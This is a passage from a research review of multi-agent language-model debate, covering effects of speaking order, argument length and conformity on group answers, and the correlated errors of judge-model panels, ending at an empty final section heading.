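In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) staged debates between two copies of a weaker model, such as GPT-4o-mini, and one stronger model, either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, each reading everything the others had said so far, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. Ten combinations of models debated 798 multiple-choice questions from four tests. Each group debated every question twice, once with the stronger model speaking first in each round and once with it speaking last.

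The researchers measured which side prevailed by comparing the group's answer with the answers the models gave alone. One question was about what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small piece of metal that fixes a gear to a shaft. Alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the shaft's diameter, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the key's thickness. In the debate, both copies of Flash-Lite spoke first and chose the thickness. Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave the same answer without ever proposing the shaft's diameter, and all three models kept that answer to the end.

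This question counts as a win for the weaker side, but the stronger model would have won it if the group had settled on the shaft. Xu and colleagues exclude questions on which both sides gave the same answer when answering alone, and questions on which the group chose an answer that neither side had started with. About 45% of questions remain, and the stronger model's influence is the share of these that it won. The table gives influence and accuracy in percent, averaged over the ten combinations.

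| Test | Influence, strong model first | Influence, strong model last | Accuracy, strong model first | Accuracy, strong model last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82.21 | 63.15 | 75.00 | 73.90 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 74.75 | 53.63 | 60.71 | 58.59 |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 81.06 | 45.23 | 53.95 | 49.30 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra problems) | 81.35 | 73.32 | 85.45 | 83.95 |
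| Average | 79.84 | 58.83 | 68.78 | 66.43 |

Speaking first raised the stronger model's influence by 21 points but raised the group's accuracy by only 2.3 points. Speaking order changed the winner on about 9% of all questions (21% of 45%), and the stronger model was wrong on some of these. The shift in influence was smallest on the algebra problems, perhaps because a model can check a peer's answer by doing the calculation.

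Order mattered most when the models were similar in ability. On SuperGPQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 80% of its disagreements with Flash-Lite when it spoke first, but only 22% when it spoke last. The drop was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash against the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, from 89% when it spoke first to 70% when it spoke last. Similarly, the order of two answers affects judges' verdicts most when the answers are close in quality.

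The formula that separated quality from position in judges also roughly estimates the effect of order alone. Applied to the average influence figures of 79.84% and 58.83%, it implies that the side speaking first would win about 62% of disagreements if the two sides were otherwise equally persuasive.

However, the advantage may not come entirely from speaking first. The weaker side always had two speakers, so a stronger model that spoke last had usually read two opposing answers before giving its own. When it spoke first, the next model had read only one answer. The experiment can't separate the effect of speaking early from the pressure of a majority.

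Debates in both speaking orders scored above the 62.3% that the stronger models scored alone. But a model answered four times in a debate and only once alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

### Making the last speaker less agreeable

If late speakers lose influence because they accommodate what they have just read, a less accommodating speaker should lose less influence. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding personality instructions to the debates in which the stronger model spoke last. In the less agreeable version, they told a model to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided", while in the more agreeable version they told it to favour compromise. The table shows the change in percentage points from the same debates without these instructions.

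| Instruction | Stronger model's influence | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Stronger model more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weaker models less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Weaker models more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |

Making the stronger model less agreeable recovered almost half of the influence it had lost by speaking last, and about 70% of the lost accuracy. On the question about the key, Gemini 2.5 Flash now kept its answer and criticised the other two models, which both switched to the shaft in the second round.

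Giving the stronger model more influence did not always make the group more accurate. When the stronger model was less agreeable and the weaker ones were also more agreeable, the stronger model's influence rose further, from 68.4% to 71.4%, but the group's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The weaker models were sometimes right, and a group that always followed its strongest member would miss those correct answers.

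These results suggest that speaking late does harm partly because it gives a model something to agree with. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers did not try the instructions on a stronger model that spoke first. If stubbornness increased that model's influence just as much, stubbornness would be a general advantage in debates rather than a remedy for speaking late. The wording of the instructions may also matter. In a check with one pair of models, a simpler instruction to be less agreeable gave an accuracy of 74.2%, no better than the 74.4% without any instruction.

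A developer who knows which model is stronger can let it speak first, which gave slightly higher accuracy (68.8%) than making it less agreeable (68.1%). The study does not show whether preference training causes the problem, because it did not include base models.

### The same answers in a different order

By contrast, *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that answers listed later in the prompt had more influence. Ten copies of a model answered each question independently, then each read the others' answers and revised its own. The experiment kept the initial answers fixed and changed only the order in which the prompt listed them.

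Putting the correct answers last raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on logic puzzles from 70.4% to 81.8%, and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B's from 41.2% to 64.0%. More capable models gained less. GPT-4o-mini improved by 3.2 points on the same puzzles, and Qwen-Plus, which was already at 94%, did not improve.

In a more extreme test, Qwen2.5-7B read 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions to the same puzzle. Across the three puzzles tested, it answered correctly 78% to 100% of the time when the correct solutions came last, and 0% to 4% of the time when the incorrect solutions came last. Adding ten incorrect solutions after 40 correct ones reduced its accuracy to between 20% and 52%.

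A developer can't put the correct answers last without knowing which they are. Zhang and colleagues propose putting the most common answer last instead. This usually improved accuracy by less than 4 points.

The two studies are compatible because they change different things. Zhang and colleagues reordered finished answers, which affects only how much weight a reader gives to each. When models speak in turn, the order also affects what the later ones write. In the debate about the key, Gemini 2.5 Flash spoke last in the first round, but it repeated the others' answer. Its own answer never appeared in the debate, so it could not benefit from a late position.

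The loss also can't be seen in the transcript, which shows three models agreeing from the start. Researchers looking for disagreement collapse would miss it unless they had also asked each model the question separately.

The influence figures of Xu and colleagues combine both effects. Researchers could separate them by showing the messages from a finished debate to a fresh model in different orders. Any remaining effect would come from the position of the text alone.

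### Debaters who may not concede

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models argue opposite sides of 145 moral and opinion questions for three turns each. The models were told never to concede, so the second speaker was not allowed to yield to the first. Claude 3.5 Haiku then decided which side was right. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second one won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings.

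The usual explanation for the second debater's advantage is that it can respond to the first debater's latest argument, while nobody can respond to its closing argument. The advantage may also come from how the debaters got their sides. The first debater chose a side after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own. Models often switched sides to suit this judge, which left the second debater with the side the first had originally favored.

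However, the real judge did not adopt the described views, and models were generally more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed. The first debater may therefore often have chosen the side that was harder to defend. On average, the judge favoured the same side of a question in 86% of its verdicts, regardless of who argued for it, so a debater that chose the less favoured side could lose many debates. The second debater's advantage may come partly from the side it argued rather than from speaking second.

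The first speaker can also have the advantage when debaters are assigned sides. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) assigned two debaters opposite sides of a controversial topic and let them argue until they agreed. The first speaker won 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and the side. That is close to the 62% estimated above for two equally persuasive sides. In most of these debates, one debater was told to be rude, but the first speaker had an advantage with or without rudeness.

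A likely reason the results differ is who decides the debate. The first speaker can win by persuading the second when the debaters must agree, but when a judge decides, the second speaker can use its extra chance to reply. Both arrangements are common. A survey, *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), found that 39.1% of the debate systems it covered left the decision to a judge or another designated model.

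### Answering in turn or at the same time

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared the two formats on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose posts on which commenters had strongly disagreed. Each model picked one of five verdicts, and a debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

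GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed in the first round on 66.1% of posts when they answered at the same time, on nearly 90% when Claude spoke first, and on only 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. GPT-4.1 therefore often accepted verdicts that it would not have given independently. Claude disagreed with GPT-4.1 more often after reading its verdict than when they answered at the same time, so speaking first does not help every model against every opponent.

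When one earlier speaker in a round gave a verdict, the next speaker's odds of giving the same one rose by an estimated factor of 9.20 for GPT-4.1, 5.21 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.03 for Claude. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise give a certain verdict 30% of the time, reading it from one earlier speaker would raise that to about 80%.

Of the three models, GPT-4.1 conformed the most when it saw another model's verdict before giving its own, and the least when it had already answered. In simultaneous debates with Claude, it changed its first verdict on 3.1% of posts, while Claude changed its verdict on 28.2%. Hussain and Nielbo's models read their peers' answers without seeing their own earlier ones, so their conformity rates may not predict well what happens in a debate where every model answers first.

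Speaking order also affected the group's verdict. When all three models took turns, they agreed on almost every post. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, GPT-4.1 steered the group towards clearing the writer of blame on more than 70% of posts. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Agreement in the first round is stronger evidence when the models answer simultaneously, because neither has yet read the other's verdict. Two models answering this way agreed on 66.1% of posts. When GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, agreement rose by about 24 percentage points, and a reader of the transcripts could not tell the additional agreements from the rest.

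Some order effects remain from the second round on, because each prompt lists the other models' answers in some order. Shuffling the list stops one model from always having the best position, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between a random order and a fixed one.

It is also unclear which format gives more accurate answers. The moral dilemmas have no answer key, and Xu and colleagues did not test simultaneous debates. A fair comparison would give the same models the same factual questions in both formats, with an equal number of attempts.

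### Early choices in a long queue

Early speakers can also influence a much larger group without giving any arguments. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 720 copies of a model, each with a different persona, recommended songs one after another. Each copy chose four of 48 newly written songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. The copies could see how many recommendations each song had already received. The researchers ran eight of these sequences for each of 13 models, and also had 1,440 copies of each model choose without seeing any counts.

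In 12 of the 13 models, the choices of the first 30 copies predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among independent copies did. When the prompt also listed the most recommended songs first, this was true of all 13. The eight queues often ended with different favourites, although the model and the songs were the same. In the original experiment, with human participants, early choices were the better predictor only when the most popular songs were listed first.

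More capable models were generally less affected, and models that reason before answering were about half as unpredictable as the others. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite for chains of models that assess applications, where larger models tended to pass on the first model's decision unchanged. The tasks differ in that a model choosing songs sees only a count, while a model assessing an application also reads the earlier models' reasons. The paper suggests that more capable models write reasons that are harder to dispute.

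## One long-winded peer: does the length of an argument change the group's answer?

A peer might also gain influence over a group by writing more than the others. In the main experiment on this question, a longer argument for a wrong answer lowered the accuracy of two small models by almost nothing to 10 points. But the longer arguments also had room for more reasons, and experiments that add text without adding reasons have had conflicting results on whether length alone persuades.

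### From one sentence to three paragraphs

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one model read five peers' answers, in random order, and give the group's final answer. Four peers tried to answer correctly and gave a one-sentence reason. The fifth was told to defend a particular wrong option as persuasively as possible, inventing facts or authorities if that helped. Its argument ranged from one sentence to three paragraphs. All six participants were copies of the same model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-14B.

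Many of the questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias. A BBQ question describes two people, such as a man and a woman, and asks which of them did something. The unclear version leaves out the information needed to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, while the clear version includes it. The other questions came from MMLU-Pro and from MetaTool, which asks whether a request needs an external tool and which of ten tools would suit it.

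The table shows the final answer's accuracy in percent. For comparison, it includes groups with two wrong peers who each wrote one sentence.

| Questions | 7B: one sentence | 7B: three paragraphs | 7B: two wrong peers | 14B: one sentence | 14B: three paragraphs | 14B: two wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ gender, unclear | 97.9 | 94.0 | 91.4 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| BBQ gender, clear | 77.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 81.4 | 71.9 | 65.1 |
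| BBQ race, unclear | 94.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.1 |
| BBQ race, clear | 85.8 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 91.4 | 81.2 | 73.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.8 | 36.9 | 36.4 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 45.2 |
| MetaTool, tool needed or not | 57.8 | 56.9 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 53.5 | 40.9 |
| MetaTool, choice of tool | 73.8 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 68.2 |

The smaller model lost 3 to 4 points on every kind of BBQ question. The larger one lost about 10 points when the text settled the answer and almost nothing when it didn't. Each kind of BBQ question has about 3,000 examples, so these losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The changes on MMLU-Pro are much less certain, and the larger model's loss there is only 10 questions out of 1,400.

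Ko and colleagues suggest that one wordy peer can do as much harm as additional wrong peers. For the smaller model, three paragraphs from one peer often did about as much harm as a second wrong peer. For the larger model on clear BBQ questions, a second wrong peer did considerably more harm, partly because it replaced a peer that was trying to answer correctly.

The larger model's drop in accuracy on clear questions followed the arguments' actual word count quite closely. On the gender questions, its five-sentence arguments averaged 117 words and its one-paragraph arguments 111, and accuracy was almost the same, at 77.5% and 77.2%. Over the full range of 53 to 254 words, accuracy fell by roughly 5 points per 100 extra words.

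### Why clear questions suffered more

A long argument did more harm when the text contained the answer, which seems odd. Ko and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be robust under uncertainty but more vulnerable to wordy misinformation. The way they chose the wrong answers suggests another explanation. The wrong peer defended whichever option came after the correct one in the list. On unclear questions, it always had to accuse or credit a person without any evidence in the text, while on clear questions it sometimes only had to argue that the evidence was insufficient.

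In one example, a man has just started getting counselling at a crisis centre, and a woman there is an experienced therapist who was able to help. The question is who provides counselling. Several peers correctly named the woman, but one wrote five sentences arguing that the text didn't give enough information. The 14B model agreed with that peer, explaining that the text never explicitly said she was counselling him. Length helps an argument like this because each sentence can raise another doubt. Comparing the clear questions where the peer argued for "unknown" with those where it named the wrong person would show whether this explains the 10-point loss.

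The two models are also hard to compare because each read arguments it had written itself. On clear gender questions, the 14B model's three-paragraph arguments averaged 254 words, while the 7B model's averaged 175. The 14B model's arguments may also have been better. When a 14B peer replaced the 7B peer that gave the wrong answer in a group of 7B models, accuracy on these questions fell from 77.2% to 75.2%, even with one-sentence reasons. The 14B model may therefore have read stronger arguments rather than being easier to persuade.

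Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Ko and colleagues also had o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, give the final answer, but they varied only the number of wrong peers. One wrong peer writing a single sentence lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the race questions by at most 0.2 points. It is unknown whether three paragraphs would have lowered it more, and no one seems to have repeated the length test on newer models.

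### Two answers under the same word limit

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) varied the length of two competing answers shown to a judge. One model explained the correct answer neutrally, while another defended a common misconception in confident, emotional language. A judge from the same model family then had to pick the correct answer. They gave both answers the same word limit, from 30 to 300 words in steps of 30, and tested five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

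Their measure gives confident mistakes more weight:

weighted error rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

A judge's confidence is its own rating, as a fraction of 5, multiplied by the probability it gave its verdict. A judge that rates itself 4 out of 5 and gives its verdict a probability of 92% has a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74. Suppose it is wrong in that case and right in three others, with confidences of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.36. Its weighted error rate is 0.74 / 2.00, or 37%, compared with an unweighted rate of 25%.

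For most of the models, this rate was lowest when the limit was around 90 to 120 words. Above that, Mistral 7B's rate rose again, Phi-4 14B's stayed fairly low, and the rates of a small Llama model and Granite 8B had risen again by 300 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers lack the detail a judge needs, while long ones leave more room for emotional language to sway the judge.

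Both answers had the same length limit, so this experiment doesn't show that a judge favours the longer of two answers. The true answer may still have been shorter, since its writer had instructions to be concise. Only the false answer was emotional, so a higher limit may have allowed more rhetoric as well as more words. Because of the weighting, the rate can also rise when a judge becomes more confident in its mistakes without making more of them.

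### Filler instead of reasons

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that length itself persuades. In the study, Hunyuan-7B, a small reasoning model, argued for a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly. Hunyuan-7B writes out its working before it argues. The researchers removed this working or replaced it with other text, and kept the argument that followed.

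| Text accompanying the argument | How often Qwen adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own working | 65.8% |
| Padding symbols, same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens, same length | 61.6% |
| A concluding sentence repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's working on the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless padding worked nearly as well as real reasoning, and longer padding worked better. The rate was 47.0% with twenty padding symbols and 67.8% with a thousand. But extra text didn't always help. The rate fell in the last row, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to reasoning that was flawed or contradicted the argument. Including one sentence that stated the conclusion among the padding, at the same total length as the original working, raised the rate to about 73%. Repeating that sentence up to ten times made little difference.

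The long messages may have disrupted Qwen rather than persuaded it. Padding symbols and random tokens are unlike what a peer would normally write, and they separate the question from where the model answers. That could make the model use the question less and rely more on the nearby wrong answer. The correct option was also always A and the wrong one always D, so a disrupted model that shifted towards the last option would have looked persuaded. Ordinary prose on the same subject, without any reasons for the answer, would be a better filler.

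Two other experiments found less effect from extra text. Hu and Qu inserted six neutral lines, such as a reminder to review the question carefully, before asking small models to answer again. The models abandoned 19.7% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% after a simple request to double-check. This 9-point difference may overstate the effect of length, since a reminder to review the question also encourages a model to reconsider its answer. When Kumarappan and Mujoo padded a user's bare assertion to the length of a full peer discussion, the rate of yielding rose only from 44.0% to 45.5%.

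Filler may therefore do little by itself but strengthen an existing argument. The difference could also come from the models, because Kumarappan and Mujoo tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Zhao and colleagues ran their filler test only on Qwen2.5-7B. Prompts that made debaters wordier also did not consistently give them more influence in the previous section's turn-taking debates.

The quality of the arguments affected Llama more than padding did. When three named peers gave nearly nonsensical arguments instead of persuasive ones, Llama's rate of yielding fell from 75.75% to 30.25%. When the arguments appeared as Llama's own earlier replies, the rate fell only from 97.75% to 93.00%.

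### Empty and specific reasons on newer models

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on newer models in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They told a model that it had previously given the correct answer, then showed it a wrong answer from one peer in four forms. The peer gave only the answer, asserted that it was correct, added two paragraphs of empty justification, or gave a plausible but wrong explanation specific to the question. The empty justification claimed, for example, that the answer "fits the overall context of the question". The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

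| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Empty justification | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific wrong explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The empty justification was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion. If length alone were persuasive, the empty justification should have worked better than the assertion on all three models. It did so only on GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, and it made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to follow the peer. Even the GPT-4o result is fragile, since empty justification beat a bare answer by only 2 points in a repeat with different materials. Specific explanations beat empty ones on every model, by 9 to 25 points.

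The specific explanations were about 100 tokens longer than the empty ones, so length could have contributed to that gap. Length is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a somewhat larger increase in empty text had no consistent effect. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary debates, since the researchers selected questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. That selection also makes GPT-4o look easier to mislead relative to the other two models.

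Hao and colleagues also ran an ordinary debate, in which peers could be right or wrong. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and, when they disagreed, answered again after seeing either their peers' answers alone or the answers with full reasoning. In 487 cases, a copy switched to a peer's answer after reading the reasoning but kept its own when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only its peers' answers. Of these switches, 146 corrected a mistake, 166 replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another. Including the reasoning used about 55% more tokens but hardly changed how often the group was right. The majority vote was correct 77.18% of the time with answers alone and 77.35% with reasoning.

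### Separating length from content

An experiment that settled the question would give every model the same prepared messages, so that differences between writers couldn't affect the result. Each message would defend the same wrong answer in one of four versions:

| Version | Reasons | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Short argument | 1 | 50 |
| Short argument with neutral background on the subject | 1 | 250 |
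| The same reason, spelled out at length | 1 | 250 |
| Several different reasons | 5 | 250 |

If adding neutral background made the short argument more persuasive, length alone would have an effect. If five reasons persuaded more models than one reason at the same length, content would matter too. Explaining a single reason more fully is an intermediate case, because it can make the argument easier to follow without adding a new reason. Independent readers would have to check that the longer version didn't add any.

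The researchers should record how often the model adopts the peer's answer as well as how often the model is right. Ko and colleagues reported only accuracy, which also falls if a long message confuses the model into choosing an option that is neither correct nor the peer's. The researchers should put the background text before the argument in half the trials and after it in the rest, so that the effect of the argument's distance from the question is not mistaken for persuasion.

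The design also needs a long-winded peer that is right, since Ko and colleagues lengthened only wrong arguments. If long correct arguments fixed as many answers as long wrong ones made incorrect, limiting the length of peers' messages would remove both effects and leave the group no more accurate.

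## Panels of judges and councils whose members rank one another

Developers often replace a single judge model with a panel, hoping that the judges' biases will cancel out. This works only if the judges err in different directions. If every judge prefers longer answers, voting won't remove that preference. Judges that discuss their verdicts can also pass errors to one another. In recent experiments, discussion made verdicts less stable and sometimes moved scores further from human ones. Panels that only vote avoid this problem, but their votes provide much less information than the same number of independent votes would.

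### Judges that discuss their verdicts

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion makes judges less biased. A judge scored two answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher score won. A critic, whose instructions encouraged it to disagree, then objected to the verdict and gave its own scores. The judge could revise its scores or keep them, and its verdict after three rounds was final. The researchers tried nine pairings of judge and critic, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

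They also tested a meta-judge, which reads the verdicts of two to four judges that have not seen one another's work. It either selects one or writes its own.

To measure bias, the researchers ran each comparison twice, once normally and once with a single change to the prompt. They swapped the two answers, lengthened the second one, added a claim that most people prefer one of them, or asked the models to reason before judging. Consistency is the share of comparisons where the final verdict stayed the same, so a higher figure suggests less bias. The table averages results from the nine pairings over 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from CALM-Alignment, a set with human preference labels. The last column compares meta-judges with the same models judging alone.

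| Change to the prompt | Judge alone | After one round | After three rounds | Effect of using a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 78.1% | 68.7% | 69.0% | +0.1 points |
| Second answer lengthened | 74.1% | 65.7% | 65.9% | −1.1 points |
| Claim about the majority added | 73.2% | 68.8% | 69.1% | −2.6 points |
| Reasoning requested first | 83.1% | 72.1% | 72.7% | −2.0 points |

The first round of debate lowered consistency on all four tests, and two more rounds barely changed it. Debate also made larger models less consistent. DeepSeek-V3's consistency under swapping fell from 82.1% to 71.5% on MT-Bench when it debated a copy of itself. Meta-judges lost far less consistency, and those that read four verdicts and wrote their own were 2.7 points more consistent under swapping than a single judge.

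Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But a debate can also change verdicts at random, especially if the critic has to look for objections. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and discussion reverses a share f of them at random, independently in the normal and the altered version. A consistency of c then becomes

1/2 + (c − 1/2) × (1 − 2f)²

If f is 9%, the predicted consistency under swapping falls from 78.1% to 68.9%, almost exactly as observed. The same f predicts 66.2% for the lengthened answers and 72.3% for the request to reason, which are also close to the results. Only the claim about the majority fits badly, since the prediction is 65.6% and the observed figure is 68.8%. Random reversals could therefore explain most of the drop without any increase in bias. The consistency figures include no baseline from repeating the debates with an unchanged prompt, which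 would show how many verdicts change anyway.

Consistency also doesn't show which way a judge's preference changed. A judge that stopped preferring an answer because it was padded would look as biased as one that started preferring it for that reason.

### Adding a debiased member

If critics pass on their own position bias, a critic without that bias should do less harm. Ma and colleagues built one by applying PINE to Qwen1.5-32B, an older model. PINE changes how a model processes the two answers so that their order in the prompt no longer matters. The table shows how consistent the judges were after three rounds when the answers were swapped.

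| Judge | Critic | MT-Bench | CALM-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 64.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3-70B | 76.5% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen with PINE | 83.1% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | None | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Llama 3.3-70B | 72.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Qwen with PINE | 82.1% | 78.8% |

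With the debiased critic, GPT-4o-mini was more consistent than it was alone. Llama was also more consistent on one test, but remained 3.5 points below its solo result on the other. Both models did better than with any ordinary critic in the table. This suggests that some of the loss of consistency in ordinary debates came from critics whose own judgments depended on the order.

The older Qwen model may also have been a less persuasive critic, and a judge's consistency doesn't change if it ignores its critic. Testing an ordinary Qwen1.5-32B as the critic would have distinguished between the two explanations, but none of the reported pairings includes that model.

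Adding the debiased model to a meta-judge's pool made little difference. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own verdict after reading four others, its consistency was 81.9% on MT-Bench and 85.4% on CALM-Alignment. Adding the debiased model as a fifth member changed these figures to 81.7% and 86.3%. Meta-judges that had to select an existing verdict chose the debiased model's less often than chance. They had no information showing that this model was unaffected by order, and newer models may have written more convincing explanations.

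### Agreement that moves away from human scores

Because stable verdicts can still be wrong, *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores with human scores on 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles, all scored from 1 to 5 on several criteria. In the main panel, a strict judge and a lenient judge scored a text independently, then read each other's scores and reasons over four further rounds. The panel's score was the average of their final scores. Both judges were copies of the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with six models.

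The table gives average results. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human score, in points on the five-point scale, and the rank correlation measures how closely a method's ordering of the texts matches the human ordering.

| Method | Essays, error | Essays, rank correlation | Summaries, error | Summaries, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
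| Two neutral judges in discussion | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges in discussion | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| The same, with scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

The single judge came closest to human judgments on every measure. Most of the panel's extra error came from the strict and lenient roles. On the essays, discussion between judges in these roles added 0.291 to the error, while discussion between neutral judges added 0.089. On the summaries, the neutral judges did almost as well as the single judge.

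Pairing a strict judge with a lenient one did not balance their scores. People gave the essays an average of 3.49, while the strict judge alone gave 2.73 and the lenient one alone gave 3.57. After discussion, the two settled on an average of 2.90, below the midpoint of 3.15. The strict judge evidently influenced the lenient one more than the reverse, perhaps because a critic can always find some flaw in a text. The lenient judge alone had an error of 0.582 on the essays, lower than the neutral single judge's.

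A panel whose judges agree more can be less accurate, as two of the six models show. Qwen3.5-27B's strict and lenient copies ended only 0.002 points apart on the essays, but their error was 1.281, compared with 0.938 for the same model judging alone. Gemma3-4B's copies remained 0.56 points apart, and their average was as accurate as a single judge's.

Hiding the scores made the two judges disagree more and usually made their average less accurate, so the panel's errors did not come from the judges copying each other's scores. Assigning the roles to different models did not solve the problem either, since none of the four combinations that Song and colleagues tried beat the best single judge.

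The critic in *Judging with Many Minds* and the strict judge here both had instructions that pushed them towards objections, so these results are better evidence against such roles than against discussion in general. With Qwen3.5-27B, the neutral judges had a lower error than a single judge, at 0.864 compared with 0.938 on the essays and 0.734 compared with 0.799 on the summaries.

### How many independent votes a panel has

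Judges that vote without discussion cannot persuade one another, but they may still make the same mistakes. The cost depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Averaging n independent votes divides the random variation in the result by n. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, the variation shrinks less, and n votes are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Five votes with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. A hundred such votes would be worth 1.98, and no number of them could be worth more than 2.

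In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes amounted to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes.

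In the main test, the panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, a developer can identify the best member only by checking verdicts against known answers. The panel did beat its average member, which was right 67.5% of the time in the main test.

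Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of pairs, whereas the majority was wrong on 36.9% of pairs when at least one judge dissented. But Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with similar accuracy would be wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Pairs of judges from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Some of the answers counted as shared errors may not be wrong, because people often disagreed about these sentences too. On the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine votes were equivalent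 to 2.67 independent votes.

Panels do better in some other tests. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which evaluates how AI agents handle risk, five judges individually matched the reference label in 63.0% to 74.1% of 243 cases. In the 86 cases where all five agreed, their verdict matched the label 97.7% of the time. Unanimous cases are probably the easiest, so the high figure does not show that the judges' errors were independent. A developer could still accept the unanimous verdicts and send the rest to people.

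Judge models can also agree closely with one another while matching human opinion reasonably well. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual writing and translation, agreement was 0.82 among three judge models and 0.69 among three people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judges' average score correlated at about 0.8 with the people's average. The judges were therefore a fair substitute for the human panel, but their closer agreement did not make them a better authority than the people they were meant to imitate.

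A panel is most at risk of agreeing on a wrong answer when all its judges lack the same information. *JuryProbe* (2026) examines panels that check facts without a reference text, where several judges may accept the same false claim. It proposes estimating how likely such shared errors are and checking risky approvals against evidence, because another judge of the same kind would add little.

### Agreement produced by a shared bias

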